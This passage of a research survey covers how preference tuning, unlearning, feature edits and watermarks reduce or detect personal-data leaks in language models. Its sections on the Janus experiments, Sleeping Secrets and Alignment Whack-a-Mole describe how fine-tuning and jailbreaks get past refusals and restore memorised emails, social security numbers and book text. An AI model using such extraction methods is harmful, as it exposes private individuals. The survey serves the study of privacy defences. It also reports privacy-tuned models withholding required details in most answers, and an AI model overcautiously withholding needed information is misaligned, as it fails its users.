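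### Training on pairs that hide personal data

*PrivacyMind* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to reduce leaks with DPO. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on medical questions and answers, then trained them to prefer answers with names, organisations and addresses masked. They measured leakage as the share of output words that an automatic tool tagged as one of these items. DPO lowered this share by only 4% to 14%. Fine-tuning on examples that showed a leaking answer followed by a masked one lowered it by 9% to 49%, depending on the data, the model and the wording.

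Part of that score did not come from leaks. On one dataset, the 7-billion-weight model scored 0.023 after ordinary fine-tuning and still scored 0.013 after fine-tuning on text with all the tagged items removed, so more than half of the score came from other names or tagging errors. DPO lowered the score to 0.020, a reduction about a third as large as the one from removing the items.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries. The summaries included patients' names, which the models did not need for this task. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the text just before a name and checked whether it wrote that name next.

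The researchers compared DPO with differential privacy and with unlearning, which trains a model to give chosen names a lower probability. In each DPO pair, the rejected text was the original and the preferred text was the same passage with its personal details masked. The table shows how many correct names each model produced when they sampled 32 completions per passage. It also gives a score for the quality of the largest model's follow-up plans.

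| Training | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion | Quality, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on hospital records | 82 | 164 | 478 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 | 133 | 226 | 0.74 |
| With differential privacy | 91 | 85 | 264 | 0.72 |
| Followed by unlearning | 43 | 138 | 202 | 0.64 |
| Followed by DPO | 42 | 25 | 14 | 0.70 |

DPO worked better on larger models, but the other two methods did not. The first row shows that the largest of the original Llama models produced 478 correct names, even though the hospital's records are private and these models were almost certainly not trained on them. The model must have guessed common names or picked them up from the surrounding text. DPO cut the count far below that level, so it seems to have taught the model to avoid writing names where they would normally appear, whether memorised or guessed. That protects patients, but it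 does not show that the model has lost the names it memorised.

The results for the smallest model also varied a lot between training runs. In one test, the researchers counted every name from the records that a model wrote, even if it belonged to another passage. Over several runs, the average was 1,562 names after ordinary fine-tuning, 1,343 after DPO and 327 with differential privacy. The standard deviation was over 1,000 for both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The paper gives no standard deviations for the larger models, where DPO did best. Under repeated sampling, the smallest model produced 107 correct names when DPO was combined with differential privacy, more than with either method alone.

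A developer would normally add privacy pairs to other preference data, which could make the model worse in other ways. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tested this on Gemma models with 270 million and 2 billion weights. They started with 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness, then added as many as 1,076 privacy pairs. In each privacy pair, the rejected answer revealed one of 100 invented identifiers and the preferred answer withheld it.

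The privacy pairs made the identifiers much less likely. In the larger model, their average log-probability per token was −7.3 without privacy pairs, −11.8 with 269 pairs and −31.9 with 1,076. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the more helpful answer a higher probability stayed near 60%. For harmlessness, the share fell from 46% to 43% in the smaller model as the number of privacy pairs increased. In the larger model it dipped slightly and then rose to 49%, with wide variation between runs. All of these harmlessness figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they provide little evidence of how much privacy training would reduce harmlessness in a model that had learned it.

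The privacy result is also weaker than it looks, because the model without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers. A log-probability of −7.3 means a chance of roughly 1 in 1,500 for each token, so there was little leakage to reduce. The test used the same 100 identifiers as the training pairs, so it doesn't measure whether the model would protect a new one. The researchers warn that the result is not evidence of resistance to extraction.

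Yang and colleagues also tried membership inference on the preference pairs, using the probabilities that the larger model gave to each answer before and after tuning. Without privacy pairs, a pair from training scored higher than an unused pair 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding privacy pairs lowered the overall figure to between 60% and 63%, because the privacy pairs themselves were hard to detect. With 1,076 privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were still as easy to detect as before, at about 81% each.

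### Preferring paraphrase to recitation

DPO can also target recitation in general. For *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) searched a million web documents for passages that a model could continue almost word for word, and kept the 16,000 closest matches. They had a larger model paraphrase each passage, then used DPO to make the paraphrase more likely than the original.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and on Tulu 3, a version of the same model that had gone through ordinary instruction and preference training. They also trained Tulu 3 to follow an instruction that either permits or discourages copying. They counted a passage as recited if the output matched more than half of it in the right order.

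| Model | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | Famous texts recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 33.4% | 15.6% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO, copying discouraged | 7.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO, copying permitted | 16.1% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

Ordinary training reduced recitation slightly more than ParaPO did, and the model could still recall famous texts. The model may have become less likely to continue a passage because it had learned to answer questions instead. If so, a chatbot that rarely recites a text may still have memorized it.

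The same model recalled more than twice as many famous texts when copying was permitted as when it was discouraged, which is direct evidence that the memory was still in the weights.

ParaPO is poorly suited to protecting personal data. A good paraphrase of "Ben Morgan moved to 12 3rd St. in May" still contains the address, so training on the pair would lead the model to disclose the address in a reworded sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not target reworded facts and does not fully address privacy risks.

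### Teaching which disclosures suit the context

An assistant that writes emails for its user has to disclose some personal data. A restaurant needs a name, a date and the number of guests for a booking, but not the user's medical history. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this distinction. They used 729 invented tasks, each with a list of required details and a list of restricted ones. The reward was the share of the required details that appeared in the answer minus the share of the restricted details that did.

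If the email contains all three required details and one of two restricted ones, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An email with every detail scores 0, as does an empty one, so the model gains nothing by withholding everything. For each task, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

Lan reports that the share of answers without any restricted detail rose from 46.9% to 75.0% after training in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. But only 48.4% of its answers also contained everything the task required, up from 29.7%. Some of the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. On that benchmark, a 14-billion-weight model leaked in 51.2% of its helpful answers before training and in 34.4% afterwards. Instructing the model to consider the context first, without training, reduced the rate to 44.4%.

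The reward is based on exact keyword matches, a method Lan calls simple but coarse. If the restricted keyword is "diabetes", an email that mentions insulin injections loses no points.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used human judgements instead. They recruited 599 people to compare answers written by AI agents and to mark where an answer leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. Two people agreed 78% of the time on whether an answer leaked. The researchers then tried two kinds of reward. One came from a model trained to predict these judgements, and the other from a model without that training that could read people's comments on the same task while it scored new answers.

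The table compares both with the keyword reward on Nemotron, an open model with 4 billion weights, and includes two commercial models that had none of this training.

| Model | Leaked | Left out something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on judgements | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
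| Scorer that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The best small models leaked less than Claude Opus 4.7, but they left out needed information in more than half of their answers, and two of the three rewards made this worse. A model that says too little would therefore look good in a study that reports only leaks.

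The test used only tasks on which other models had already leaked personal data, so these rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges and may have favoured its own answers.

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent's failures to train a small second model, which then advises the agent at each step. *PrivAct* (2026) uses preference training to build privacy into the agents themselves. Tamber and colleagues could not compare it with their own method because neither its models nor its preference data are public.

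### From small models to commercial ones

When researchers plant secrets in the training data, they know exactly which ones a model has seen and can compare it with a control model that has not seen them. This makes the Google experiments good evidence that the reward model protects its training data. The exact rates are less likely to hold for real personal details, because these appear in varied wording and an unknown number of copies, while each planted path had a fixed form and about 15 copies.

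Model size could change the results in either direction. Larger models memorise more, but in the hospital experiment DPO suppressed names best in the largest model it was used on, which had only 8 billion weights. Szep and colleagues caution that larger models and reasoning models may behave differently. Pappu and colleagues repeated parts of their study with Gemini Pro, a much larger commercial model, and with ordinary conversations as well as code. They again found very little memorisation of the reward model's data, so this finding is the most likely to hold for commercial RLHF.

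Outsiders usually cannot compare a commercial model before and after preference tuning, because companies offer only the tuned version, but they can measure what that version still leaks. In a test quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the testers ran each prompt five times. The model disclosed different details on different runs of the same prompt.

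## Tests of whether tuning removes personal data or only hides it

When a preference-tuned model refuses to give out Ben Morgan's phone number, tuning may have removed the number from its weights or only taught the model to refuse. A user cannot tell which by chatting with the model. Further training can reveal the difference, because it can undo a refusal but cannot bring back a number that the model no longer holds.

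The chance that the model discloses the number is

P(number) = P(answer) × P(number | answer),

where "answer" means that the model replies with some number instead of refusing. Suppose the model always answered before tuning and was right 80% of the time. If tuning makes it refuse 999 times in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the chance of disclosure falls to 0.08%, but it returns to 80% once further training removes the refusals. If tuning had erased the number, the second factor would have fallen too, to about 1 in 10 million for a seven-digit number. Removing the refusals would then produce only guesses.

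### How the test works

Researchers train the tuned model further on other material and check whether the old data returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had gone through unlearning and trained each on some of the facts that the unlearning had targeted, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the facts had stayed in the weights.

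Correct answers can also become more common because the new training material contains them or teaches a pattern that makes guessing easier, such as the usual form of a company's email addresses. The best control is a matched model that never saw the data and receives the same further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses such a model as its reference because a model trained without the data should not recover it.

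Guessing can account for a large share of apparent leaks. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three open models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. On average, 90% of each address that the largest model completed correctly already appeared in the prompt, compared with 50% of those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only items that overlapped little with the prompt, the models recovered almost none. This test can miss real memorisation, because a model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. Comparing the model with a matched one avoids that problem.

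Failure to recover the data is weaker evidence than success, since different training material might still bring it back.

### The Janus experiments

In an early test on personal data, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model on their own examples. They trained GPT-3.5 on a few real names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then asked the model for the addresses of 1,000 other people. It got 69.9% right. Jailbreaks also got the unmodified model to answer, but none of the addresses it gave were correct.

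The jailbreaks had already overcome the refusals, so the fine-tuning must have done something more. It may have restored access to memorised addresses, or it may have taught the model to write addresses in Enron's style, which the model had rarely done under the jailbreaks. Nobody outside OpenAI could train a version of GPT-3.5 without the Enron emails, so the experiment has no matched control. Llama 2, whose training data probably left out these emails, gave no correct addresses after similar fine-tuning. This seems to be only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 remembered the addresses, because a model with no memory of the emails should still have guessed a few from the format, and the fine-tuning may just have worked badly on Llama 2.

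The researchers had more control over GPT-2. They trained it on private data, then on Wikipedia articles until it largely stopped revealing that data, and finally on a small set of real examples. The table shows the share of other people's details that the largest version gave correctly.

| Type of detail | After the Wikipedia training | After fine-tuning on real examples |
|---|---|---|
| All email addresses in the Enron archive | 0.11% | 35.19% |
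| Addresses outside Enron's own domain | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Social security numbers, from another dataset | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Recovery was about ten times lower for addresses outside the company's domain, so most of the 35% probably depended on Enron's address pattern. The social security numbers are better evidence than GPT-3.5's 69.9% that tuning brought back memorized data. The model went from about 1 correct number to about 34, out of 1,618, and a nine-digit number is almost impossible to guess from a username.

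Chen and colleagues also compared the internal activity of a small GPT-2 model before and after unlearning the addresses. The last layer changed a lot, but most earlier layers changed little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, found the same pattern in most of the 19 unlearning methods they tested, which included versions of DPO. When they then tried a method that acts on several layers at once, fine-tuning still recovered about 30% of the private items.

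### A matched control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran the control that the GPT-3.5 experiment lacked. They trained six open models with up to 4 billion weights on 3,000 names and email addresses based on the Enron archive, and then on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to extract. They then fine-tuned each model on examples it had written itself, without supplying any real records. The models revealed between 6 and 21 more of the 100 target addresses than they had before this fine-tuning.

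For the model with the largest gain, the researchers also built a matched version that had never seen the 100 addresses:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Had trained on the 100 addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

A model can get 13% of the addresses by guessing. Fine-tuning did not improve the guesses, so the 21-point gain depended on the first model's earlier exposure to the addresses. In a further test, the fine-tuning examples involved only people absent from the original data and included none of the target addresses. The gain was still 15 points, which could not have come from copying those examples.

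However, the method worked only where names and addresses followed a pattern. Li and colleagues had derived the names from the addresses, so that alice.smith@ became Alice Smith. When they paired names with random strings, accuracy fell from 95% to 1% during the Wikipedia training and rose only to 2% after the attempt at recovery. For addresses outside Enron's domain, the method raised accuracy only from 46.0% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on real pairs raised that figure to 80.7%, so someone who already has a few genuine records may be able to recover many more, although part of this gain could come from better guessing. A phone number is more like a random string than a work email address is, so ordinary further training may make phone numbers harder to recover than work addresses.

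In these tests, the models had lost access to the addresses through unrelated training. The researchers also tested deliberate suppression using negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that makes selected answers less likely without offering better ones. Fine-tuning then recovered almost nothing, with accuracy going from 71.0% to 71.3% after mild NPO and staying at 32.0% after strong NPO.

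That result is encouraging for privacy tuning, but it comes from one small model and one way of trying to recover the data. It also conflicts with the 88% that Deeb and Roger recovered after unlearning. They suggest a possible reason, that unlearning may look more robust when researchers plant the facts by fine-tuning than when the model learned them in its original training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) offers some support for treating the two cases separately. In a model with 70 million weights, a probe trained to detect naturally memorised text performed at or barely above chance on secrets planted by fine-tuning.

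### Books in commercial models

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested much larger models, using copyrighted books instead of personal data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose in an author's style, then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning material. The models made 100 attempts at every passage. For each book, the researchers measured coverage, the share of its words that fell within a run of at least five words matching any of the model's outputs.

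Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35% coverage on books by the author they had trained on and 49% on books by other authors. The longest copied passage exceeded 460 words.

Llama 3.1 provides the most direct comparison, because Meta publishes its weights from before and after instruction and preference training. The largest model's coverage was 92% before this training and between 10.5% and 24.5% after it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the tuned model on novels by Haruki Murakami, its coverage of other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, so much of the text that came back must have stayed in the weights during the earlier training.

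Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text and that the long passages are genuine, but rejects the coverage figures. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a good writer of English will produce many five-word phrases by chance. The plot summaries could also supply phrases. If a summary mentions that Frodo and Sam went to a marsh one night, a model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised it. Cooper would have liked the same test run on books published after the models' training, where any coverage would be a false positive. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even after fine-tuning on invented stories, with no copied passage longer than 18 words.

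The current version of the paper breaks down the matches by length, which Cooper had found missing. For books by other authors, 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6%, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in matches of 50 words or more. The paper also estimates chance coverage at 11%, by comparing each book with outputs written for unrelated books. That estimate leaves out phrases given away by a book's own summary, so the true rate of false positives is probably higher. Average coverage is a poor measure of how much the models had memorised, but the evidence of memorisation is strong for certain titles, such as *Coraline*, 69% of which GPT-4o reproduced in passages of 50 words or more.

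A phone number is too short to meet a 37-word standard. Length matters because long matches rarely happen by chance, but a test on personal data can also show that a match is unlikely to be chance by using a matched model or items that are very hard to guess. The book results are also weak evidence of how much personal data would return, because popular books gave the highest coverage and most people's details appear online far less often.

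### What this means for ordinary users

Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the weights contain, from extraction, which concerns what the model writes. Fine-tuning experiments can prove memorisation, but they change the model, as Cooper points out about an earlier attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues. Most users never use the changed model. Recovering 63% of addresses after fine-tuning does not show that the original chatbot would disclose 63% of them, or any.

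Cost also affects who could repeat such an experiment. Cooper estimates that producing the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Most of that paid for testing 81 whole books, but a search for one person's address would need far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues spent less than $20 fine-tuning Llama 2.

### Edits to internal features

Some researchers try to suppress personal data without retraining the model. They edit its internal activity as it generates text, using a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into many features, each ideally representing one idea. They look for a feature linked to a type of personal data, such as phone numbers, weaken it, and check whether the model gives the real number a lower probability.

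Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, argue that a lower probability does not prove that the edit reached the cause of the leak. Any large disturbance can make a model worse at predicting text, including the secret. To test this, they changed the model's activity h to

h′ = h + αzd,

where d is the feature's direction, z is its strength and α = −2, which reverses the feature's contribution. They then made an equally large change in a random direction and compared the two.

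The team tried 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal data, using three models with 8 or 9 billion weights that had been trained on invented medical records. In 17 of them, the edit lowered the average log-probability of the secret by at least 0.3, which makes a typical token about a quarter less likely. That may not stop a leak, because a correct digit that falls from 90% to 65% is still the model's first choice. The researchers therefore also required the secret to drop in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the edit to have at least five times the effect of a random one on both measures. Only 1 of the 36 edits met all these requirements.

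For names in one layer of the Gemma model, the random change lowered the probability more than the edit to the chosen feature did in all 50 test cases. The edit to the chosen feature and another that failed also lowered the models' scores on medical and general exams by between 12 and 34 points, while the one that passed changed the scores by at most a point. These results would be expected if many of the edits were simply disrupting the model. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features without looking at the secret's probability, and 146 of 150 had about the same effect as a random direction.

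An edit that fails this test may still protect people, because a disrupted model can fail to produce a phone number. But the edit leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without it gets the original behaviour back.

### Who is exposed

The risk is greatest for people whose details are in models with published weights. Anyone can download such a model, fine-tune it and run it without an output filter, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. Keeping personal data out of the training text protects people better than teaching these models to refuse requests for it. Meta reports that, before training Llama 2, it tried to remove data from sites known to hold a lot of personal information.

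A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can inspect customers' training material and filter what the customised model writes. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found no effective protection in the services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, and OpenAI acknowledged their results. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that OpenAI was screening the training material for an experimental GPT-4 service, but cited other researchers who had got around the screening. A search for real personal data would probably also miss the training material used in the later experiments, since one used published novels and another used examples that the models had written.

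Output filters have the advantage that fine-tuning does not change them. Google's recitation filter still blocked some replies from the fine-tuned Gemini and identified the book each one matched. A personal-data detector could run on customised models in the same way, but it would have the same weakness with bare phone numbers. Providers can also withhold token probabilities, which the method in *Sleeping Secrets* needs.

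Users of a closed chatbot cannot change its weights, so these experiments do not measure how often such a chatbot discloses personal data. But users may not know whether a business has customised the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that models tend to recover unlearned content even after fine-tuning on harmless material. A shop that trains its chatbot's model on its own customer-service replies could therefore weaken the protection unintentionally.

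## Experiments with watermarks in outputs and in training documents

An output watermark can help show later which model produced a text, image or recording, and a document watermark can help show whether a developer trained on the marked documents. Unlike filters and preference tuning, neither type of watermark stops a disclosure.

### The green-list watermark

The best-known output watermark for text, which a University of Maryland team proposed in 2023, uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into green and red tokens. It makes a new division at every step, based on the previous token, so a word may be green after "the" and red after "a". It then adds a bonus δ to the model's score for each green token, which multiplies the token's probability by e^δ before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

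Suppose "rainy" and "wet" each have a 50% chance of coming next, only "rainy" is green, and δ = 2. Since e² is about 7.4, the chance of "rainy" rises to 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or 88%. Either word fits, so a reader doesn't notice the change.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens, without running the model. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary and G of a text's T tokens are green, the detector calculates

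z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

If the watermark favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 140, z is (140 − 100)/√50, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score this high by chance.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If all 10 tokens of a reply are green, z is only 3.2, and one in 1,024 unmarked replies of that length would also be all green by chance. A bare phone number is even harder to mark, because changing a digit would make it wrong.

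### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which selects each token by a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the program draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities, and the same token may be drawn more than once. The watermarking key and the four preceding tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each token in each round. The program compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. To detect the watermark, a program recalculates the scores for the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

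With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability on average over the random scores. Google tested this version on live traffic, and user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses showed no loss of quality. This version gives no protection against leaks, because a memorised phone number is as likely to appear as it is without the watermark.

The watermark is weak where the next token is predictable. If the model gives the next part of a phone number a probability of 99%, all eight candidates are that same token 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and the tournament cannot affect the output. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger models, and that RLHF can have the same effect.

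Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of it for Claude in August. By December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 Claude models supported it, although the mark may be unreliable on six older ones if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added SynthID to images in May and to audio in July. In October, OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the EU but did not name the method in that update. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among Google's other partners.

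A detected watermark is limited evidence that a model leaked personal data. According to Anthropic, it shows that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If someone finds their address on a watermarked web page, Claude may have reproduced it from its training data, or the page's author may have typed it in and asked Claude to improve the wording.

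Ben would also have trouble checking for the mark himself. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for some business customers and for organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. OpenAI offers the public a tool that checks images and audio.

### Why a strong watermark disturbs recitation

A strong green-list watermark can reduce copying as a side effect, which is partly why watermarks and leak prevention are easy to confuse. To reproduce a memorised text, a model has to generate one particular token at each step, and about half of these tokens are "red", meaning the watermark makes them less likely.

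Suppose the model gives the correct next token of a phone number a probability of 99%, that token is red, and the green tokens have a combined probability of 0.5%. With a bonus of 2, the model still writes the correct token 96% of the time. A bonus of 10 multiplies the green tokens' probabilities by about 22,000 before rescaling, so the model writes the correct token less than 1% of the time.

In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024) tested a watermark bonus of 10 on five open models with 2.7 to 30 billion weights. They measured perplexity on passages that the models had very probably trained on. The probability that a model assigns to a passage of n tokens is its perplexity on that passage raised to the power −n.

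On the largest model, a watermark variant with one fixed green list raised the lowest perplexity among the passages to 5.1 times its original value. An increase of that size makes a 32-token passage more than 4 × 10²² (5.1³²) times less likely.

That factor is so large mainly because the passage is long. At the same rate per token, a four-token phone number would become only about 680 times less likely (5.1⁴). When the researchers gave the model the first 20 tokens of each passage, the lowest perplexity rose to 3.4 times its original value, which would make the phone number about 130 times less likely. These figures for phone numbers are extrapolations, because the researchers tested passages of 32 to 512 words and did not target personal data.

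They also hide large differences between numbers. If half the vocabulary is on the green list, about one in 16 four-token numbers would consist entirely of green tokens, and the watermark would make the model slightly more likely to write those numbers. The key stays the same between tries, so the same people would be unprotected every time.

The watermark also had less effect on the text that the models predicted best. In the test above, the lowest perplexity rose by 4.1 times its original value, while the average rose by 34.1 times. On extracts from books, the increases were 1.6 and 36.4 times. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on repeated copies of book extracts. A strong watermark made the model's continuations of heavily memorised extracts much less similar to the original text.

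Random changes to the model's scores worked about as well as the watermark. With changes of the same strength, the lowest perplexity rose by 4.0 times and the average by 34.3. The protection therefore comes from disturbing the model's scores, which also makes ordinary text worse. The researchers found, however, that quality fell more slowly than recitation. A developer can prevent recitation more directly with a matching filter. The result does not apply to the version of SynthID-Text tested on Gemini, because that version leaves the average probabilities unchanged.

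### The effect on membership inference

Membership inference tests usually rely on a model giving higher probabilities to its training texts than to other texts, and a watermark distorts those probabilities. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one the model wasn't trained on, which is 50% for random guessing.

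The watermark lowered the AUC by as much as 16.4 percentage points, but often by much less. On the largest model, the AUC of a test based on perplexity alone fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. Weaker membership inference protects people such as the patients of a clinic that trained a model on its letters, but it hinders anyone trying to prove that a company trained on their stolen records.

The researchers then adapted a test based on a text's least likely tokens. A red token can look unlikely merely because of the watermark, so the adapted test divides the probability of every green token by e^δ. This puts green and red tokens back on roughly the same scale. The correction helped in 95% of cases and raised the AUC by as much as 4.8 points. On 128-word passages, it raised the largest model's AUC from 70.0% to 73.1%. The tester must know the green list and the bonus δ, and must have access to the model's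 token probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

### Marks in training documents

The owner of a collection of documents can watermark them before publishing them. If a model later recognises the mark, its developer probably trained on the collection. The simplest mark in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) is a random string at the end of every document. A website could hide this string in the code of its pages. Another mark replaces some letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets.

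The owner tests a model by comparing its loss on the inserted string with its loss on many other strings drawn in the same way. Suppose the forum where Maria Costa wrote about her depression added one string to all its threads. If a model has a lower loss on that string than on 999 others, the chance of this result without training on the string is 1 in 1,000. The owner can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance, which ordinary membership inference does not allow.

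In small models, marking more than about 200 documents added little, while longer strings gave clearer results. To test a large model without training one, Wei and colleagues used hashes, which are random-looking strings of digits and letters that computers calculate from data. Many hashes were already in the training text of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. The researchers could reliably detect those that occurred at least about 90 times. One 128-character hash gave a very strong signal after 12 occurrences, but 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a strong signal.

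These marks depend on memorisation, as leaks of phone numbers do, so a developer who prevents memorisation may also erase the marks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy could do this.

### Invented facts

A developer can also find and remove repeated strings. To make marks that are harder to remove, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented facts and described them in different words in each document. Their main example is Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish of pheasant, okra and papaya. The owner checks whether the model assigns these details a higher probability than alternatives, such as France as the pie's origin.

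In models with 160 million weights, the mark became statistically significant for every document length once there were 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the training text. It weakened as the researchers added more of the other text. The documents passed two standard deduplication filters and a third filter that the researchers had designed to find watermarks. The third filter did catch the random strings and a mark made of identical English passages.

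The team then further trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. The watermark was still clear after the model was also trained on trivia questions. When the researchers asked about the pie, the model gave the right detail 76.5% of the time. An owner can therefore use this test on a chatbot that does not reveal token probabilities.

The 1,000 documents made up about 0.5% of that further training, which came shortly before the test, so the same number would probably leave a weaker mark if spread over a large model's entire training. Training on trivia questions is also a mild test of the mark's durability, and it does not show whether the mark would survive preference tuning that teaches a model to decline questions.

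### The July 2026 study

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) combined output and document watermarks. They had a language model paraphrase 1,500 fictional documents with a green-list watermark, then trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on the paraphrases. A model trained on marked text becomes slightly more likely to predict the same green tokens. To detect this, they ran the trained model over the marked documents, counted how often its most likely next token was green, and compared that count with the counts for a million random keys.

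They divided the documents into groups, each with its own key, and varied how often the model saw each group. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing models trained on a marked group from models trained on an unmarked version of the same documents.

| Documents per group | Seen once | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 375 | 56% | 72% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
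| About 188 | 60% | 71% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| About 94 | 57% | 65% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the top row are the least certain, because each rests on only two marked and two unmarked trials. For the smaller groups, the test was little better than guessing when the model had been trained on the documents once, and developers typically use much of their training text only once.

Detection was harder in larger training runs of 10 billion tokens. The test could not detect the marked documents when they appeared once and made up about 0.005% of the text. It clearly detected them only when they appeared 8 or 16 times and the model was trained from scratch. One of the two keys in these runs also tended to give higher scores than the other on models trained without marked text, so an owner with such a key could wrongly accuse a developer.

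Most of the older tests, which use the model's loss, did better, with an AUC of 97% to 100% even for the smallest groups seen once. But they require the loss values, and some also require comparison texts known to be outside the training data or a set of comparison models. The watermark test requires only the model's predictions, although getting a prediction for every token of every document would be expensive on a commercial service.

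German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), in *LexiMark*, report much smaller requirements. They replaced unusual words with even less predictable synonyms and needed about six samples to show that a model had trained on a dataset, compared with about 40 without the mark. They used fine-tuning or continued training, which gives the marked text much more influence than a model's original training would, so six samples are probably too few for a document scraped from the web.

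Document marks are most useful to organisations with large collections, such as newspapers, forums and hospitals. Ben, whose address appears on a few pages that other people control, cannot mark those pages, and no one can mark text that a developer has already collected. A successful test proves only that the developer used the collection. The model may still be unable to reproduce any particular person's details from it.

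### How well marks survive editing

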